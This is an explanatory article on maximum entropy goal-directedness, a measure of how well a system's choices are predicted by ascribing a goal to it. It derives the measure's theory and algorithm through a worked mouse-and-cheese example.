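# Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG)

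## The question the measure answers and how to model the system

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well a system's choices can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a given goal. It equals the best predictive accuracy possible under that assumption minus the accuracy of a uniform guess, which assigns every available action the same probability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) introduced MEG in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, along with algorithms for computing it. They developed it partly because many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals, and partly because pursuing goals is a large part of what philosophers mean by agency.

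The MEG paper is by Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, of Imperial College London, the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind. They presented an early version at a safety workshop at ICML in 2024 and the full paper as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS that December. Both are large machine-learning conferences.

The running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which side (S). The mouse then moves left or right (D) and either gets the cheese or does not (T). Suppose that over many trials it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. A mouse that moved at random would get the cheese in half of the trials, so this one does better than chance but falls some way short of perfect. MEG measures how strongly these moves support the claim that the mouse seeks cheese.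 In this case it is 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69, where a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural.

### Goals as aids to prediction

The idea behind MEG comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. One can trace the physics of its circuits, follow its program step by step, or assume it will make the most rational move for a player that wants to win and knows the position. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance, and argued that it was the only one an opponent could manage against the best chess computers of the day. He also gave the example of a mouse with a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict where the mouse will go without knowing about its training or nervous system.

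A decade later, Dennett (1981) set out the method step by step in *True Believers*. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. On Dennett's account, if this method reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. MacDermott and colleagues keep the core idea that an observer may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what the system does.

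Ascribing a goal to a system is useful only if it improves on some prediction that was available without the goal. Otherwise the recipe would work on everything, as Dennett illustrates with the lectern in a lecture room. If we ascribe to the lectern a wish to stay at the centre of the civilised world and a belief that it is already there, the recipe correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett answers that we gain nothing from this ascription, because we already knew that the lectern would not move.

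MEG builds in a comparison of this kind, but its baseline is a uniform guess, which is weaker than what an informed observer may already know. If a modeller gives the lectern two "actions", staying and leaving, and a utility for staying, the lectern gets the maximum score. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), an earlier causal account of agency that inspired MEG, describes a similar case, in which a rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water through a pipe only because it happens to be the right size to block it. A system can therefore score highly without passing Dennett's full test, and it matters a good deal whether the modeller has picked something that could plausibly count as a decision.

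Two further remarks by Dennett help explain the measure's form. The intentional stance seldom identifies a single chess move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. This makes a correct prediction more probable, and a measure of predictive success should count that improvement. Dennett also starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as the evidence requires, so the stance can still describe a mouse that wants cheese but misses it one time in five.

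In the neighbouring field of inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer from a system's behaviour which reward function it is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions typically fit the same behaviour equally well. MEG instead measures how far a system can be seen as pursuing a goal at all.

### The mouse as a causal network

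Computing MEG requires a model of how the variables in a system affect each other. MacDermott and colleagues use a causal Bayesian network, a graph of random variables in which arrows represent direct causal influence and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Each variable has a probability distribution conditional on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying these distributions together gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables.

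For the mouse, code the move D as left or right. The cheese's side affects the move, because the mouse sees it, and the side and the move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The arrows therefore run from S to D, from S to T and from D to T, and the joint distribution is

P(S, D, T) = P(S) · P(D | S) · P(T | S, D).

The first factor is one half for each side. The second is 0.8 for the move towards the cheese and 0.2 for the move away. The third is 1 or 0, since the mouse gets the cheese exactly when D matches S. The chance that the cheese lies left, the mouse goes left and it gets the cheese is thus 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. (A modeller could code the move as "towards" or "away" instead. The arrow from S to T would then be unnecessary, and the mouse would get the same score. The examples below of a push to the left and of a missing arrow from S to D, however, depend on coding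 the move as left or right.)

The network is causal because it also gives the right answers about interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. For example, an experimenter might push the mouse to the left whatever it sees, written do(D = left). We find the consequences by deleting the factor P(D | S) from the product and setting D to "left" wherever it remains. The mouse now gets the cheese with probability 0.5, because the cheese is on the left half of the time. In trials where the mouse goes left of its own accord, it gets the cheese with probability 0.8, because its own moves, unlike the experimenter's pushes, carry information about where the cheese is. Pursuing a goal means having an effect on the world, so MacDermott and colleagues define their measure on causal models, which distinguish these two probabilities.

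### From a network to a decision problem

So far the model contains no choices or goals. D is a random variable like the others, and an observer could estimate its distribution by watching the mouse. The first step is to label D as a candidate decision and T as the outcome the mouse might care about, then add a utility variable U with an arrow from T to U. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

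The result is a causal influence diagram (CID). MacDermott and colleagues take the definition from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which uses such diagrams to work out what a trained system has an incentive to do. A CID has the same kind of graph as a causal network, but it divides the variables into decisions, chance variables and utilities, and it assigns no probability distribution to the decisions. Decisions are usually drawn as squares, chance variables as circles and utilities as diamonds. Utilities have no arrows leading out of them. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can observe when it acts, so the arrow from S to D now means that the mouse sees the cheese before it moves.

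A policy fills the gap in the diagram by giving the probability of each action for each thing the decision-maker can observe. The observed mouse's policy is "towards the cheese with probability 0.8, on either side", and putting this back into the diagram restores the original network with U attached. Other policies fit the same diagram, and the modeller can compare policies by expected utility, which is the average of U under the policy (or of the sum of the utility variables, if there are several). The observed mouse has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that chooses at random has 0, one that always goes to the cheese has 1, and one that always goes the other way has −1.

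The observation arrow is easy to get wrong, and a mistake can badly distort the score. Suppose a modeller forgets that the mouse can see the cheese and leaves out the arrow from S to D. The cheese is on each side half of the time, so a mouse that always finds it goes left in half of all trials and right in the other half. Without S, this policy is the same as a coin flip, so the mouse would score zero solely because of the error in the diagram.

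MacDermott and colleagues also describe a larger decision problem, in which a mouse moves twice and the cheese is at the far left or far right of the grid. The mouse does not know its own position or the cheese's, but before each move it can smell which direction the cheese is in. The CID for this problem has a decision variable for each move.

When the decision-maker can see the whole current state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, an MDP has a state, a decision and a utility that depends on that state. The current state and decision together determine the probabilities of the next state. The mouse that moves once is an example. The first state is which side the cheese is on, the first decision is the mouse's move, and the second state is whether it got the cheese. The utility depends on that second state, and later decisions have no effect. The mouse that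 relies on smell does not fit, because a smell gives only partial information about the state. It would fit if it could see the whole grid. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had already drawn MDPs as CIDs in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), so MEG needs no separate theory for them.

### Why the utility is a hypothesis

An observer can record where the cheese was, which way the mouse went and whether it ate, but the new variable U is a conjecture. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as a hypothesised mental state added to the model. A second observer who thought the mouse was avoiding the cheese could assign a utility of −1 to getting it, and one who thought the mouse did not care could assign the same utility to both outcomes. Neither choice would change the network of S, D and T. A score therefore always applies to a policy together with a utility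 function, and "the goal-directedness of the mouse" is incomplete unless the utility function is specified.

This differs from the model that inspired it. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse on ice slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. The mouse's utility, 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise, is one of the variables in the model. Their method uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities, so it assumes the utility is already among them. MacDermott and colleagues assume only variables that describe ordinary facts about the world and supply the utility themselves. This is closer to Dennett, who thought the prediction was the same whether one called the things ascribed to a chess computer desires or something more cautious.

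In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue from this kind of set-up that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. The mouse might want this particular cheese or any cheese, and it might or might not want cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. The variable T, with its two values, cannot distinguish these goals, and no calculation can determine which of them the modeller should have specified.

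They are right about that, but it concedes less than it seems to. Dennett had already distinguished the decision to adopt the intentional stance, which is a free choice, from how well the stance would succeed, which is an objective fact. Likewise, people may reasonably disagree over which outcome variable and utility to use, but once they agree on those and on the policy, they must all get the same number. That number cannot show that anything inside the mouse corresponds to U.

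### Randomness and the accuracy of a forecast

The remaining ideas come from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random variable is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log p, the average of −log p over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the most any coin can have. A coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.500 nats, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

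Expected log probability measures how good a forecast is. The forecaster states a probability for each outcome, the coin lands, and the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result. Averaging over tosses gives the expected score, which is never above zero, and higher is better. Here are four forecasts for the coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time:

| Forecast probability of heads | Expected log probability (nats) |
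|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.80 | −0.500 |
| 0.90 | −0.545 |
| 0.99 | −0.929 |

The true probability scores best, at exactly minus the coin's entropy. Overconfidence lowers the score. The forecast of 0.99 correctly favors the more likely side but still scores worse than a forecast of 0.5, because one toss in five lands on the side it gave a probability of only 0.01. A forecast of 1 would score minus infinity. For the same reason, "the mouse wants cheese, so it will certainly go to the cheese" is a poor forecast for a mouse that sometimes misses.

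A goal hypothesis therefore has to yield probabilities, and the principle of maximum entropy can be used to choose them. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed that someone with partial information should adopt the highest-entropy distribution consistent with it, as the least biased estimate. With no information about a coin, that distribution gives each face a probability of one half. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses two coins and reports only that they show 1.6 heads per round on average. The coins might always land the same way up, with both heads 80 percent of the time and both tails otherwise. This distribution fits the report and has an entropy of 0.500 nats. Two independent coins, each with an 80 percent chance of heads, also fit the report and have an entropy of 1.001 nats, the highest possible. The principle selects the independent coins because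 the report gives no evidence of a link between them.

In MEG, the partial information is a level of expected utility, and the distribution to be chosen is a policy. The same principle gives the uniform guess when there is no information about utility. Since both forecasts come from this principle, any difference in their accuracy is due to the utility hypothesis.

Measuring MEG takes four steps, in a fixed order. The first is to model the system, as above, as a decision, an outcome and a conjectured utility. The second is to build the predictor by finding the most random policy at each level of expected utility. The third is to score the observed policy by taking the accuracy of the best of these predictions and subtracting the accuracy of a uniform guess. The last is to check whether the apparent interpretation of the score is correct, given the variables used to compute it.

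## Building the predictor: the most random policy at each level of success

An optimal policy is a bad predictor of a mouse that sometimes misses, because it gives mistakes zero probability. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had the same problem with a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that was optimal for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. They then tried to infer the costs that the controller was minimising from these flights. An existing method, which looks for costs that would make the observed flights optimal, performed poorly because no optimal flight under any costs had the same features as the noisy ones. Their own method worked despite the errors, because it only needs a random policy that matches the flights on average.

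MEG handles imperfection in a similar way, but with a separate predictor for each level of success, from the worst possible to the best. MacDermott and colleagues cover every level to avoid assuming that only optimal agents pursue goals.

### The maximum entropy policy set

Call a number u attainable if some policy has expected utility u. For the mouse, every number from −1 to 1 is attainable. Definition 3.1 of the MEG paper then builds the set of predictors in two stages. For a utility function U and an attainable u, let

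Π(U, u) = the policies with the highest causal entropy among all policies π with E_π[U] = u.

The maximum entropy policy set, Π(U), is the union of Π(U, u) over every attainable u. Causal entropy measures how random a policy's actions are. When there is only one decision, causal entropy is the entropy of the action given what the decision-maker sees, averaged over what it might see.

In the mouse example, an expected utility of 0.6 means that the mouse gets the cheese in 80 percent of trials. One mouse might find the cheese 80 percent of the time on either side, while another might always find it on the left but only 60 percent of the time on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.500 nats and the second 0.337 (the average of zero and 0.673), so only the first belongs to the set. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese and gets it 80 percent of the time gives no reason to expect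 a difference between left and right.

Ziebart and colleagues proved that the maximum causal entropy policy also has the best worst-case expected log probability of any forecast, given the constraints that the true policy is known to satisfy. For the mouse, the forecast of 80 percent on both sides scores −0.500 against every policy with an expected utility of 0.6, including the lopsided one. Forecasting the lopsided policy would score −0.337 if the mouse followed it, but minus infinity if the mouse sometimes missed on the left.

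The set must also be small, or it would contain a good predictor of any behaviour. A policy for the mouse consists of two numbers, its chances of going to the cheese when the cheese is on the left and when it is on the right. All possible policies fill a square, and the maximum entropy policies lie along one diagonal, where the two chances are equal. The lopsided mouse is off the diagonal, so even the best predictor in the set describes it imperfectly.

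### Why the entropy is causal

Entropy needs a more careful definition when there are several decisions. The second running example is a corridor. A decision-maker starts in the middle and moves twice, each time one square to the left or right, and it sees its position before each move. Its utility is 1 if it ends two squares to the right of its starting square, and 0 otherwise.

The causal entropy of a policy π is

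H_π(D || Pa_D) = −Σ E_π[log π(D | Pa_D)],

where the sum runs over the decisions D, and Pa_D stands for what the decision-maker observes when it makes decision D. Each term conditions only on information available at that moment. The obvious alternative is to condition every action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. In the corridor that would be useless. The later positions reveal which way each move went, so the entropy would be zero for every policy, even a pair of coin flips.

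Another alternative is the entropy of the entire trajectory, states and actions together. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) splits this quantity into the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's own transitions. The second part is a problem because a policy can raise it by seeking out unpredictable events. Suppose a decision-maker with no goal faces two buttons. One always lights a white lamp, and the other lights a red or a green lamp with equal probability. Trajectory entropy is highest when all three colours are equally likely, which means pressing the second button two thirds of the time, whereas causal entropy is highest when each button is pressed half of the time, as a prediction that assumes no goal should be. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the excess supplied by the environment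 "bonus entropy".

The same bias still appears in objectives for exploration. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analysed one such objective, the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards randomness in the actions plus randomness in the next state. In their five-state example, one action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works, and every optimal policy learns that fact with probability only one third. An explorer might have reasons to prefer noisy outcomes, but a measure of goal-directedness with this bias would count that preference as part of having no goal.

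Ziebart and colleagues tested whether the difference matters for prediction. They simulated three agents chasing and avoiding each other on a four-by-four grid, where moves could fail, and trained two models to predict the agents' actions. The maximum causal entropy model consistently predicted better than one that conditioned on future states and then averaged over them. A deterministic environment such as the corridor has no transition entropy, so the causal and trajectory versions agree.

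### The form of the policy for one decision

Finding the most random policy at a given expected utility is a constrained maximisation, and a Lagrange multiplier solves it. Take a single decision. The decision-maker sees s with probability P(s) and chooses d with probability π(d | s), and q(s, d) is the expected utility of choosing d after seeing s. The task is to maximise

−Σ P(s) π(d | s) log π(d | s), summed over s and d,

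subject to an expected utility of u, and to the probabilities summing to 1 for each s. Let β be the multiplier on the utility constraint and λ(s) the multiplier on the sum of probabilities after s. Setting the derivative with respect to π(d | s) to zero gives

P(s) · (−log π(d | s) − 1 + β q(s, d)) + λ(s) = 0.

Solving for log π(d | s) leaves β q(s, d) plus a term that does not depend on d. That term only makes the probabilities sum to 1, so

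π(d | s) = exp(β q(s, d)) / Σ exp(β q(s, d′)), with the sum over all actions d′.

This is a Boltzmann policy with rationality parameter β. Actions with equal expected utility get equal probability, and when β is positive, actions with lower expected utility get lower probability. The whole policy has a single β because there is only one constraint on expected utility, which is why the mouse's predictor treats left and right alike. Entropy is strictly concave in these probabilities and the constraint is linear, so only this policy maximises entropy under the constraint.

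For the mouse, q is 1 towards the cheese and −1 away from it. The probability of going towards it is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)), and the family looks like this:

| Expected utility | Probability of going to the cheese | β | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | +∞ | 0 |

The value 0.693 is log 2. The MEG paper's subscript for this policy, 0.8, is its success rate; its expected utility is 0.6. Negative values of β are needed because a policy can do worse than chance. For example, a mouse that reliably runs from the cheese has an attainable expected utility, so the set must contain a predictor for that level.

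Some papers use a temperature, which is the inverse of MEG's β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) divides by a temperature τ where MEG multiplies by β, so a low τ corresponds to a high β. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the letter β for the temperature, so its β is the inverse of MEG's.

### Soft value iteration

With several decisions, an early action affects both the utility and the amount of randomness available later. The one-decision solution can handle this one step at a time. Maximising the Lagrangian means maximising β times expected utility plus entropy. Substituting the Boltzmann policy into that expression gives log Σ exp(β q), a single number that combines the utility and entropy available from a state onward. Divided by β, this number can be used as an ordinary utility when solving for the previous decision.

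Working backwards from the last decision in this way is called soft value iteration. Let s be the state at time t, and let n be the last time step. For any β other than zero,

Q_n(d | s) = E[U_n | s, d],

Q_t(d | s) = E[U_t + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) | s, d] for t < n,

V_t(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_t(d | s)), with the sum over all actions d.

The resulting soft-optimal policy chooses d in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q_t(d | s)). For positive β, V is a soft maximum, equal to the best Q plus a bonus for having other actions that are nearly as good. As β grows, the bonus vanishes and the recursion approaches ordinary value iteration, the standard way of computing an optimal policy. For negative β, V is a soft minimum.

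In the corridor the only utility comes after the second move, so the calculation starts there. After a first move to the right, going right again is worth 1 and going left is worth 0. The policy goes right again with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), and V = (1/β) log(exp(β) + 1). After a first move to the left both moves are worth 0, so the policy is indifferent between them and V = (1/β) log 2. Carrying these two values back to the first move gives

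P(right first) = (exp(β) + 1) / (exp(β) + 3).

At β = 3.324, exp(β) is about 27.8. The policy goes right first with probability 0.935 and then right again with probability 0.965, so it succeeds with probability 0.9025.

After a first move to the right, the policy is less likely to go left than it was on the first move. This is because a first move to the left makes the second move irrelevant, so the policy can then flip a coin, and the extra randomness partly makes up for the lost utility. Gleave and Toyer show that in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward (here, β times its utility). The four paths through the corridor therefore have probabilities in the ratio exp(β) : 1 : 1 : 1. Right-right has probability 0.9025 and each of the three failures has probability 0.0325. Two of the three failures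 begin with a move to the left.

A policy that goes right 95 percent of the time at every move, wherever it is, also succeeds with probability 0.9025, but it makes both mistakes in only one run in 400. Its causal entropy is 0.397 nats, lower than the soft-optimal policy's 0.427, so it is not in the maximum entropy policy set.

The recursion averages V over the possible next states outside the logarithm, which matters when the environment is random. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that a version based on whole trajectories puts the average inside, as log E[exp(V)], so a single very good outcome dominates. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which a shortcut leads with equal probability to the goal, worth 1, or to a disaster, worth −100. The average is −49.5. With β = 1, the trajectory version gives the gamble a value of log(½ exp(1)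 + ½ exp(−100)), or about 0.31, as if the decision-maker could choose the good outcome with a penalty of log 2. If the decision-maker also discounts later rewards heavily enough, this version predicts that it will prefer the shortcut to a safe but slower route.

### Theorem 5.1 and where it stops

Theorem 5.1 of the MEG paper states that an MDP has exactly one maximum entropy policy for each attainable expected utility, and that this policy is soft-optimal for some β. Here β can be any real number, plus infinity or minus infinity, and β = 0 gives the uniform policy. Varying this one number therefore produces the whole set of maximum entropy policies. Choosing the β that best predicts an observed policy is a separate step.

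For every expected utility strictly between the lowest and the highest, MacDermott and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Ziebart and colleagues, which applies only if some policy that gives every action a positive probability satisfies the constraint. At the two extremes such a policy may not exist, so the soft-optimal policy has to be taken as a limit. The proof describes this limiting policy as choosing uniformly among the best actions, or among the worst, which is correct for a single decision but not in general. As β goes to minus infinity in the corridor, the probability of each of the three failing paths approaches one third, so the limiting policy goes right first only a third of the time, even though failure is possible after either first move. Choosing uniformly between the two first moves would give a causal entropy of 1.04 nats, less than the limit's 1.10. The theorem still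 holds if the policy is defined as the limit and the word "uniformly" is dropped.

The uniqueness is less obvious than the one-decision case suggests. The proof describes expected utility as a linear function of the policy, but in the corridor it is the product of two of the policy's probabilities. A change of variables fixes this by replacing the probability of each action in a given state with the probability of being in that state and taking that action. In the corridor, expected utility is then the probability of being on the right and moving right. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out this reformulation for discounted MDPs. The new variables, called occupancy measures, satisfy linear constraints, and entropy is strictly concave in them, so there is only one maximum. They correspond one to one with policies, apart from what a policy would do in states it never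 reaches.

The theorem does not extend to every problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Definition 3.1 still applies, but the set may contain several policies for the same expected utility. Suppose a decision-maker moves left or right twice without seeing anything, forgets the first move before making the second, and gets a utility of 1 if the moves match and 0 otherwise. Swapping left and right throughout any policy gives a policy with the same expected utility and entropy, so there are at least two maximum entropy policies whenever the required expected utility differs from one half. A decision-maker that remembered its first move would not have this problem, because it could choose that move at random and then repeat it.

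When Ziebart and colleagues apply their method to partly hidden systems, they assume that each decision has access to all earlier observations and actions that still matter, and they let the policy depend on that whole history. The history then serves as the state and the backward recursion works, but the number of histories grows quickly with the number of steps. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) instead restricts the policy to a limited memory. Its algorithm handles problems with tens of thousands of states, but the optimisation is no longer convex and only a locally optimal policy is guaranteed. The mouse that finds its way by smell has a well-defined MEG score, but soft value iteration on its smells alone is not guaranteed to produce the right predictors.

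### How the method differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Brian Ziebart developed most of this method to predict human behaviour in his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Among other applications, the thesis models the route preferences of taxi drivers using more than 100,000 miles of driving data. The principle is still used; for example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to demonstrations in mean-field games, which model very large populations of interacting agents.

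Ziebart's method infers a reward function from demonstrations and a list of features, which for a driver might include the distance covered and the number of turns. It finds the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's average total for every feature. Each feature adds one constraint with its own multiplier. The multipliers serve as the feature weights in the reward function, which must be linear in the features.

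In MEG the utility function is given and may have any form. MEG has only one constraint, on expected utility, and its multiplier β describes how well the system does at the goal. MEG also constructs a policy for every attainable value of the constraint, whereas Ziebart's method uses only the value found in the demonstrations.

It is tempting to skip this construction, put a known utility function straight into Ziebart's formula in place of the weighted sum, and see how well the resulting policy predicts. Researchers often do this with reward functions represented by neural networks. Gleave and Toyer note that it works well in practice, but that a non-linear reward loses the original maximum entropy justification. For measuring goal-directedness there is a worse problem, because the answer depends on the units of utility. Plugging in U directly amounts to fixing β at 1. If the utility of the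 cheese is ±1, the model mouse then goes to it with probability 0.881, and if the utility is ±2, with probability 0.982. These two predictors have the following expected log probabilities:

| Observed mouse | Utility ±1 | Utility ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | −0.13 | −0.018 |
| Reaches it 80 percent of the time | −0.527 | −0.818 |

A uniform guess scores −0.693. Doubling the utility makes the perfect mouse look more goal-directed, but it makes the forecast for the 80 percent mouse so overconfident that it scores worse than a uniform guess. MacDermott and colleagues print accuracies of −0.13 and −0.018, which are correct only for a mouse that never misses, beside the score of 0.19, which belongs to the 80 percent mouse. Readers could easily take all three numbers to describe the same mouse. The paper's objection holds for either mouse, but it reports that the mouse appears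 more goal-directed towards the doubled utility, which is true only of the perfect mouse.

The maximum entropy policy set removes the dependence on units because β can change to compensate. The best predictor of the 80 percent mouse has β = 0.693 when the cheese is worth ±1 and β = 0.347 when it is worth ±2. Both give the same policy, which goes to the cheese with probability 0.8.

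## Scoring a policy against a known utility function

The maximum entropy policy set contains one or more predictors for each level of success. To score an observed policy, MacDermott and colleagues take whichever member of the set predicts it best and measure how far that prediction beats a uniform guess. Definition 3.2 of their paper states that the MEG of a policy π with respect to a utility function U is

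MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (log π_m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|))],

where the sum runs over the decisions D and the maximum over the policies π_m in Π(U).

The observed policy π appears only in the expectation, where it determines how often each combination of situation and action occurs, and so how much weight each log probability gets. The term log π_m(D | Pa_D) is the log of the probability that the predictor gave to the action taken, given what the decision-maker could observe. The term log(1/|dom(D)|) is the log probability of that action under a uniform guess over the |dom(D)| available actions. It is the same for every predictor, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Because the expectation is taken under π rather than π_m, poor predictions in states that the observed system never reaches don't lower a predictor's score.

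### Scores for the mouse

Every predictor for the mouse gives some probability p to a move towards the cheese, whichever side it is on. Against a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, the predictor's accuracy is

0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p).

The accuracy is highest at p = 0.8, where it is −0.500. This corresponds to β = ½ log(0.8/0.2) = log 2, or 0.693. A uniform guess has an accuracy of −0.693, so MEG is the difference, 0.193 nats. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the accuracy is log p, which rises to zero as p approaches 1. Its MEG is 0.693 nats, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

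| Success rate | Expected utility | Best β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.203 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.472 | 0.495 |
| 100% | 1 | ∞ | 0.693 |

The score is far from proportional to the success rate. Going from 95 to 100 percent success adds 0.199 nats, slightly more than going from 50 to 80 percent. As long as the mouse makes any mistakes, a predictor has to assign them some probability, because an overconfident forecast is penalized heavily even when mistakes are rare.

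### Algorithm 1

With one decision, elementary calculus finds the best β. For longer problems, MacDermott and colleagues use gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves β in the direction that improves the accuracy. Their Algorithm 1 starts with some value of β and a learning rate α, and repeats three operations:

1. Run soft value iteration to find the soft-optimal policy for the current β.
2. Compute the gradient g, which is the observed policy's expected utility minus the soft-optimal policy's expected utility.
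3. Replace β with β + αg.

Once β settles, the algorithm returns the accuracy of the final predictor minus that of a uniform guess. The gradient raises β when the observed system achieves more utility than the current predictor, because the predictor then underestimates the system's competence, and lowers β when the system achieves less.

For the mouse, the predictor's expected utility is tanh(β), so the gradient is 0.6 − tanh(β). Starting at zero with a learning rate of 1, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

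| Steps taken | β | Predictor's expected utility | Gradient | Score at this β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.063 | 0.1899 |
| 2 | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.020 | 0.1925 |
| 3 | 0.683 | 0.593 | 0.007 | 0.1927 |

After three steps, β is still 0.01 short of log 2, but the score is correct to four decimal places. Accuracy is nearly flat around its maximum, so small errors in β barely change the score.

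For a perfect mouse, by contrast, the gradient is 1 − tanh(β), which is positive for every finite β, so β rises without limit. The score still converges to log 2, because the gap between them is only log(1 + exp(−2β)). The score is 0.691 at β = 3, and it matches log 2 to four decimal places at β = 5. If the policy is the worst possible, β falls without limit instead, and the score still converges.

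A program therefore needs a stopping rule, but Algorithm 1 specifies only "convergence". MacDermott and colleagues adapted an algorithm from imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, and the library's default rules give an idea of what is practical. Its inverse reinforcement learning routine stops when the size of the gradient falls to 0.0001, when no state's expected number of visits differs from the demonstrator's by more than 0.001, or after 1,000 steps, whichever comes first. For the perfect mouse with a learning rate of 1, the rule about visits would end the run after roughly 250 steps, at a β of about 3.45 and a score of 0.692.

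The library's soft value iteration has no β parameter, but a programmer can account for β by multiplying the utilities by its current value before calling the routine. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying β by a constant has the same effect on the policy as multiplying the utilities by that constant. Scaling the utilities also avoids dividing by β, which would fail when β is zero.

The right learning rate depends on the units of utility, even though MEG does not. Suppose the cheese is worth ±10 instead of ±1 and the learning rate is still 1. The first step raises β from 0 to 6, where the predictor is almost certain to go to the cheese and has an expected utility of 10. The observed mouse's expected utility is only 6, so β drops by 4 to 2, then to −2. There the predictor almost always avoids the cheese, so the next step raises β to 14. After that, β cycles through 10, 6, 2, −2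 and 14 and never converges to the correct value, 0.069. A smaller learning rate fixes this. So does a bisection search, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the best β. Bisection works because the predictor's expected utility never falls as β rises.

### Why only expected utility matters

In an MDP, the accuracy of a soft-optimal predictor takes a simple form. The log probability it gives to action d in state s at time t is β(Q_t(d | s) − V_t(s)), where Q_t is the current utility plus the expected value of the next state. Adding these terms over an episode makes every V after the first appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so on average they cancel. Gleave and Toyer use this cancellation to show that inverse reinforcement learning with maximum causal entropy is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. Here it leaves

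accuracy(β) = βu − F(β),

where u is the observed policy's expected utility and F(β) is the average of log Σ exp(β Q_1(d | s)) over the possible starting states s. F depends on the environment and the utility function but not on the observed policy.

F is also convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Soft value iteration finds the policy that maximises β times expected utility plus causal entropy, and F(β) is the value of that maximum. For any one policy, this sum is a straight line in β whose slope is the policy's expected utility. F is the maximum of these lines at each β, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. The slope of F at β is the slope of the highest line there, which is the expected utility of the soft-optimal policy. The derivative of the accuracy, βu − F(β), is therefore u minus that expected utility, which is the gradient in Algorithm 1. Since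 the accuracy is a straight line minus a convex function, it has no local maxima below the global maximum where gradient ascent could get stuck.

At the best finite β the gradient is zero, so the predictor and the observed policy have the same expected utility. The formula then gives them the same accuracy: the predictor forecasts the observed policy's actions exactly as well as it forecasts its own. A policy's accuracy at forecasting itself is minus its causal entropy. Writing h(u) for the highest causal entropy of any policy with expected utility u,

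MEG_U(π) = Σ log |dom(D)| − h(u).

The sum is the entropy of the uniform policy, which is the highest possible entropy. MEG is therefore how much randomness a policy must lose to reach the observed level of success. At the highest and lowest attainable utilities, β is infinite and the formula holds in the limit.

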